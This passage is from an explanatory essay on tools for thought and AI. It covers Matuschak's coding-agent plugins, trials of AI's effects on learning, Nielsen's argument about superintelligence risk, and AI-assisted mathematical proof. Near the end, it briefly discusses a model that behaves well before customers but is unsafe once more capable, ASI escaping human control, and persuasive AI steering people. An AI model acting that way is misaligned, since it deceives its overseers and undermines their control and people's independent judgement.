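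Dynamicland has since applied similar objections to AI generally, including agents. Its researchers want computing that anyone can see into and change, and they report that their systems become more flexible when the computer has less information. They write in their FAQ that "people do not have conversations with their tools". They think that relying on agents takes away chances to deepen relationships with real people, and they are uncomfortable with the attitude that goes with owning servants. They argue that a book can't do things for its reader but can change the reader into someone who can do more. They regard many generative tools as "outsourcing understanding" in its "most virulent form". They might cautiously allow speech transcription and text recognition for peripheral purposes, since these needn't displace learning.

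Carter and Nielsen would agree about growth, and the font tool isn't a servant, because people handle it directly instead of giving it orders. But they have little answer to the demand for visibility, since nobody can see how a font works by looking at the 40 numbers.

### Learning inside a real project

Matuschak's 2024 talk on learning describes a design meant to help learners without doing the understanding for them. He starts from a dispute in education between those who want people to learn by immersion in work they care about and those who want explicit instruction and practice. He thinks project-based courses often fail at both. In his own university computer graphics course, he implemented mathematics he didn't understand for a project he didn't care about.

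His invented user, Sam, is a software engineer who is bored at work and fascinated by brain-computer interfaces. The research papers contain too many unfamiliar topics for Sam to get started. With permission, an AI system on Sam's computer uses old coursework, current projects and browsing history to help find a starting point. The signal-processing code for one paper was never published, so Sam decides to write an open-source version.

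The system has access to the paper, the code and the dataset's documentation. When Sam asks what a setting in a line of code does, the system uses all three to explain it and links to the documentation passage it relies on. When Sam has to reduce the number of samples in a signal, the system makes an interactive figure from the project's data. Sam plays with the figure and notices that some peaks vanish.

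Then Sam gets stuck on band-pass filters, which keep some frequencies and remove others. Sam could paste in generated code without understanding it, but the system instead suggests a thousand-page textbook and marks routes through it. A 25-page route explains what the filters do and why, and longer ones cover the mathematics and how to build one. Margin notes connect each section to Sam's project. Matuschak doesn't want AI to write a separate book for each reader, because people in a field need shared texts.

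Afterwards, practice questions appear on Sam's phone, based on passages Sam highlighted and questions Sam asked. Their wording varies, and they get harder as Sam gains confidence. Longer exercises open in the project. This design addresses the faults Matuschak found in fixed memory questions. The system also points Sam to a local meetup, because Sam wants to join the people doing the research.

Matuschak presents these as early concepts and reports no trial of them, so they can't show that a real person in Sam's position would read the 25 pages when the pasted code already worked. The design also requires a system that can read everything on someone's computer, which is why he wants it to run locally.

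Matuschak gives chatbot tutors "two cheers" because they are great at answering unusual questions that the learner can put clearly, and they often get people unstuck on routine tasks. But a typical chatbot tutor has a list of things the learner should know, and treats the learner as defective until they give the right answers. If Matuschak hired a human tutor in signal processing, he would expect every session to serve his interest in brain-computer interfaces. The tutor could sit beside him, look at his work and take over for a minute. They would also get to know each other, and he could see how someone in the field thinks and what they value. The usual chatbot is more like a tutor in a windowless room, reading scraps of paper that the student pushes under the door.

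Some of this criticism was about the products of 2024. Matuschak himself said longer memory could fix the forgetting, and coding agents now work directly in people's files. The complaint about whose goals the tutor serves doesn't depend on the technology.

### Coding agents and software made of parts

By March 2026, Matuschak was using AI mainly to build new interfaces. In his MIT talk, he blames two "accidental tyrannies" for how rarely people invent them. The first is the closed app. Software is expensive to write, so companies make one product for as many people as possible, and users can change only what the company lets them change. A researcher with a new idea for a word processor has to rebuild the word processor before anyone can seriously use the idea.

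The second is the need to program. Inventing an interface takes imagination, deep knowledge of the subject and programming, but only programming is enough by itself to produce working software. So most people who invent interfaces are programmers, whether or not they have the other two. A designer who can't program has to persuade a colleague to build an idea before trying it out, and new ideas are often too vague to be persuasive. Ted Nelson spent fifty years on his alternative to the web with little chance to use it. Matuschak says the parts that others finally built were less powerful than advertised.

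Matuschak thinks coding agents, which write, run and revise software from instructions in ordinary language, are not enough on their own to solve both problems. In early 2026 he saw non-programmers using them mostly for dashboards, small automations and toys that were peripheral to their main work. He knew of no film-makers using them to change their editing software. An agent can write a small new app, but it can't rewrite Photoshop to add a new kind of brush. Litt, Horowitz and colleagues from the research lab Ink & Switch similarly wrote in *Malleable software* (2025) that products that generate an app from a prompt don't help people adjust the tools they already have or combine the new ones.

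On this view, people need malleable software, whose main working surface they can change and extend themselves. Matuschak's example is Obsidian, a writing program that lets plugins alter the text editor itself. He had agents write two plugins for it.

He made the first plugin because he likes to read outdoors and talk about the book into a microphone. To refer to a passage, he says "quote" and reads out three or four words from it, enough to identify almost any point in a book. The plugin highlights those words in the transcript, finds the passage in the electronic edition and inserts it with a link. The second plugin keeps a transcript tied to its recording, so clicking a word plays the recording from there. If he deletes a paragraph, playback skips it, and if he types a comment in the middle, the transcript splits around it.

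The plugins also work together, though neither contains any code for dealing with the other. He can insert a passage from the book into a recorded transcript, and playback skips it. This works because Obsidian uses CodeMirror, Marijn Haverbeke's open-source editor. Plugins submit their changes to CodeMirror, which has rules for combining them, rather than changing the page directly. One plugin specifies small type for certain lines and the other a yellow highlight for certain words, so the words get both. When the first plugin submits a passage to insert, CodeMirror passes the change through the second, which splits the transcript at that point.

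Such plugins are so intricate that Matuschak, an experienced programmer, had repeatedly given up on writing them by hand. *A startling glimpse of malleable software* (Matuschak, 2025) reported that an agent could build simple plugins, including one that takes the user through a to-do list with a two-minute timer, but failed to build one that places footnotes in the margin without overlaps. A year later he was getting complex plugins without supervising the code. He has also built a prototype reading program on the same principle. It brings together on one page his versions of several researchers' separate inventions, such as colour-coded citations and links to the author's talk.

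The 2025 letter also describes a limit that better agents may not remove. A generated plugin for tracking when to water plants ignored Matuschak's entry "every 2 weeks", and he had to experiment to discover that it recognised only days. He argues that even when AI does the programming, people's understanding limits how complex a system they can create, because otherwise each change adds to their confusion. He wants users to have a readable, editable description of what their software does. Matuschak, who uses the tools every day, is raising the same objection as Victor.

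Matuschak's evidence that agents help people invent comes from one year of work with two designers who could program a little, but slowly. At the start of 2025, the agents' prototypes broke after a couple of revisions. By the end of the year, the designers were regularly developing new interface ideas over several weeks. In one night, one of them built an elaborate layout system that the group had been avoiding because it seemed too big a project. The same week, the other turned pencil sketches into a working 3D display of real data. Matuschak sometimes didn't see the point of an idea until its designer had built it. He estimates that he himself builds perhaps ten times as fast with agents.

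This is a believable account by someone who was there, but it covers only three people, and he doesn't measure whether their ideas got better. It also leaves the economic problem from his 2019 essay with Nielsen unsolved, because agents that make a new interface cheap to build presumably make it cheaper to copy too. He replies to people who blame the market that hobbyists and academics, who don't need to sell anything, also produce underwhelming interfaces.

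The three also describe drawbacks. Matuschak says that working with agents all day leaves his attention fragmented and impulsive, and that he moves quickly but never gets into flow. Nio Ono, one of the designers, wrote of feeling "unleashed in a way that changes my sense of self", and in another message, "I live in an eternal present. No memory, no plan." All three have caught themselves going back and forth with agents to avoid thinking carefully about a problem. This is a serious problem for people who want to extend thinking, and Matuschak worries about it more than about the quality of the code. He accepts it for now because he is trying ideas he wouldn't have tried a year earlier.

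Since late 2025, Matuschak has been on what his website calls "para-academic leave" from his crowdfunded research. He is helping make Pico, "a conservatory for human attention".

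## Human skill and judgement as AI grows more capable

Matuschak and the two designers he worked with caught themselves using coding agents to avoid thinking. If many people do the same, they could get more done with AI every year and still become less able to work and make judgements without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and hardly show whether anyone is gaining new ones. The best evidence on skill growth comes from experiments in which researchers let people use AI and then test them without it.

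### Better with AI, worse without it

The best-known of these experiments is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. In autumn 2023 the researchers divided nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school into three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher explained a topic, and the students practised problems and then took an exam on similar problems without computers or notes. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a chatbot with the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

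Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hinting chatbot scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the textbook group in the exam. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, reports that most students with the plain chatbot just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. They mistakenly believed they had learned as much as everyone else, and the students who got hints mistakenly believed they had learned more than the others.

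The trial can't separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy, because only the chatbot that gave hints had the right answers. A current model would rarely get school mathematics wrong. The trial also covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were a novelty, and it measured only short-term learning.

Adults can lose out in the same way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

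The programmers who used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points instead of 17 but still large. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, probably because people working without the assistant had made more errors and had to fix them. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

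Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
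| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the average person without AI, so they avoided the loss but showed no measurable gain. Everyone was also told to work as fast as possible, which doesn't encourage learning, and the quiz came immediately after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted.

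Practising without AI may be harder than it sounds. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% of the next group did so despite stricter warnings.

People may also lose some willingness to try. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials in which 1,222 people did tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Those who had AI help did better while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though some may have asked because they were already struggling.

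### When people learned more

In the same autumn as the Turkish trial, the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller and their colleagues ran a trial at Harvard, published in 2025, that had the opposite result. Each of the 194 students took one physics lesson in class and another from an AI tutor in their dorm, and half of them started with the tutor. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) gives preliminary average scores of 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. Allowing for what they already knew, the students learned about twice as much with the tutor. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer.

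KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that the tutor was instructed to write no more than a few sentences, give away one step at a time and encourage students to try before it revealed the answer. It also had the correct solutions. But the trial covered only two lessons, and staff supervised the AI sessions over Zoom, so it doesn't show that students would use the tutor by choice. Kestin thought the tutor was best used to introduce a topic before class. As a homework assistant, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

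In November 2026, Li, Bray and colleagues published a much larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, which studied 7,200 students in 55 classes in applied science, technology and mathematics. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, and randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked Socratic questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. On exams without AI, the students gained 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

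Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who ran the Turkish trial with others, also co-wrote this study, so it isn't a rebuttal from rival researchers. Li and colleagues say they can't tell which designs worked. Nor can they easily separate the effect of the tools from the effect of making them, because an instructor who has just rethought a course may teach it better even without the tools.

The results in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) are the hardest to explain by design alone. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Some could use ordinary ChatGPT, with no special instructions. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most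 of those who used AI had it explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work for them wrote better essays on the day, but that advantage had gone a week later. The evidence about this group is weak because it included only a handful of people.

Human tutors aren't clearly better than AI tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) compared them in practice sessions for the GRE, the American graduate admissions test. Students gained equally from both, though the researchers discarded sessions in which students made little effort.

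These trials fit better with the idea that AI does harm when it takes over the step that would have taught the person something than with the rule that plain chatbots harm learning and hint-giving ones help, which they don't support. In the Turkish classes, that step was solving the problem, and students could skip it when the AI gave them the answer. In the essay experiment, much of the learning came from reading, and students with ChatGPT spent a larger share of their time on reading and searching and less on writing. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that designers should find out where the learning happens in a task and leave that part to the user. It would also explain why the same tool suits some people better than others. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but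 not junior lawyers'.

These experiments all test whether people acquire ordinary skills, not whether AI can bring about the cognitive transformation that Carter and Nielsen wanted from it. A tool that achieved this transformation might not raise scores on existing exams.

### AI that questions, and AI that informs

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed software that acts as a provocateur, pointing out weak reasoning and missing alternatives instead of just finishing the work. The "Tools for Thought" workshops at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, also use that old phrase for work on protecting human thinking from generative AI, as well as augmenting it.

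Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of Sarkar's idea. They asked 24 people to draw up shortlists with AI, and showed some of them short critiques beside the AI's suggestions. The critiques prompted critical thinking. The study didn't establish whether people reasoned better later without the critiques, which is what the trials of tutors measured.

A neighbouring field, AI-assisted epistemics, works on AI systems that help people and groups form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, has published design sketches for such systems, including records of how reliable someone's past claims have been and software that flags misleading rhetoric as people read. Participants in the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning built prototypes.

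Helping people form truer beliefs is a different aim from giving them new ways of thinking, as a tool for thought does. A good fact-checker improves its users' beliefs without changing how they think. Place-value digits made new calculations possible, but they couldn't show whether a tax collector's figures were honest. A new representation serves both aims when it makes mistakes easier to see. For example, when people state their predictions as probabilities, they can measure their accuracy, and a group can find out exactly where its members disagree.

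Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, so a conversation that helps someone reason can also steer them. People who rely on such a system need enough independent judgement to notice when it is steering them. The Turkish students couldn't tell how much they had learned, which is a reason to doubt that people will notice.

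### Nielsen's argument about superintelligence

In 2019 Nielsen had thought tools for thought a better bet than AGI. By 2025 he was worried about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that most people concerned about it have the wrong goal. They work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. His argument has four steps:

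1. Deep understanding of the world gives people power to do harm as well as good.
2. ASI would speed up discovery and put dangerous technologies within reach of people with little expertise or money.
3. Laws, institutions and protective technologies may not keep pace.
4. So making ASI controllable is not enough to make it safe, and work on alignment may bring the danger closer.

Nielsen's example for the first step is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had only the benefits. The argument is most serious if there is what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most of humanity. He admits that nobody knows of one. He uses fire to answer the many people who feel that a recipe for ruin must be impossible because large effects need large causes. Anyone can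 start a fire at no cost, yet Americans spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

The last step is controversial. Nielsen points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that Paul Christiano and others developed partly for the sake of safety. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped start a race towards ASI. Meanwhile, armies, criminals and idealists can build systems without the same restraints. He compares this to fire safety, which requires changes to the world as well as safer matches. He argues that the power of ASI is itself dangerous, whoever holds it, though he doesn't deny that ASI might escape human control.

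In a 2023 essay on the impact of his work, Christiano stood by his original reasons for it and argued that holding back such methods would only hide what AI could do for a while and make later progress more abrupt. This is a reasonable answer about timing, but it doesn't address Nielsen's first three steps.

The strongest reply comes from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute. Byrnes says that if one ASI becomes so dominant that nobody else can challenge it, alignment really is the goal, because everything depends on what that system does. Nielsen had already made an exception for this case, since his worry about rival systems doesn't apply when there are none. He responds that alignment is still a subsidiary goal, and that companies will pay for plenty of it anyway, so one more person does more good working on something else.

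That response is about where to work, and it doesn't show that alignment matters less. It also assumes that the market supplies the right kind of alignment work. Companies want models that behave well in front of customers, but a model could do that and still be unsafe once it was much more capable than its makers. If so, the work Byrnes cares about could be scarce even while companies spend heavily on other work they call alignment.

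Nielsen proposes that people choosing what to work on ask whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially for governance and defence. Good tools for collective judgement might pass this test. But he is unsure whether even his own work passes, because anyone who uses AI for such purposes probably strengthens the companies too.

He also rejects the idea that people can protect themselves by enhancing their own minds, for instance with brain-computer interfaces or genetic engineering. More intellectual power would probably make dangerous discoveries more likely, whether people or machines had it. He doesn't say this about software tools for thought, but it is natural to infer that a tool good enough to produce new physics would carry the same risk. The risk would probably grow more slowly, since people would still have to learn to use the tool.

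### When machines prove the theorems

Mathematicians are already learning what happens to human understanding when machines make the discoveries. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao judged in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a fully autonomous AI. That judgement became outdated in November, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 21 November announcement that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a program that tests every step of a formal argument.

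Most of what the art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao say about understanding doesn't depend on that forecast. A program like Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If someone's formal version also allows zero, a machine can correctly disprove that version, because 0*ⁿ* + 1*ⁿ* = 1*ⁿ*.

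Even a correct proof of the right statement may teach very little. Experienced mathematicians talk of a proof's "smell", an early impression of whether it will work. A good smell comes partly from a sense that the proof explains which step resolved the main difficulty, what was new, and where else the method might apply. Human authors tend to include such explanation as they write. Klowden and Tao fear that AI trained only for formal correctness will produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give no such insight. They mention solutions to Olympiad problems by the program AlphaProof that were correct but full of redundant or inexplicable steps.

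STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of a related problem. Its 2027 committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. The rule is sensible, but it is a rather weak test of understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI and viewers can't ask follow-up questions.

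Klowden and Tao still favour AI, provided that people direct it at human needs and use it to extend human understanding. For the medium term, they suggest using it freely to look for errors in human work, but never trusting it to produce more than people or proof checkers can verify. They expect mathematicians to spend more time on motivation, rough reasoning and deciding which results matter, partly because these are harder to score automatically, which makes it harder to train AI to do them. Proof itself seemed fairly safe from automation until recently, so these tasks may be safe only temporarily.

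For the longer term, their model is chess. No grandmaster has beaten the best programs for many years, yet people play as keenly as ever, and they use the programs to train, to revise old theories of the game and to explore new ones. Players take some of what the programs find into their own thinking, which is close to what Carter and Nielsen hoped for. The comparison is less comforting in one respect, because nobody outside chess depends on players understanding a program's moves. Engineers and scientists use mathematics, and somebody has to know what a theorem means before anyone can use it well.
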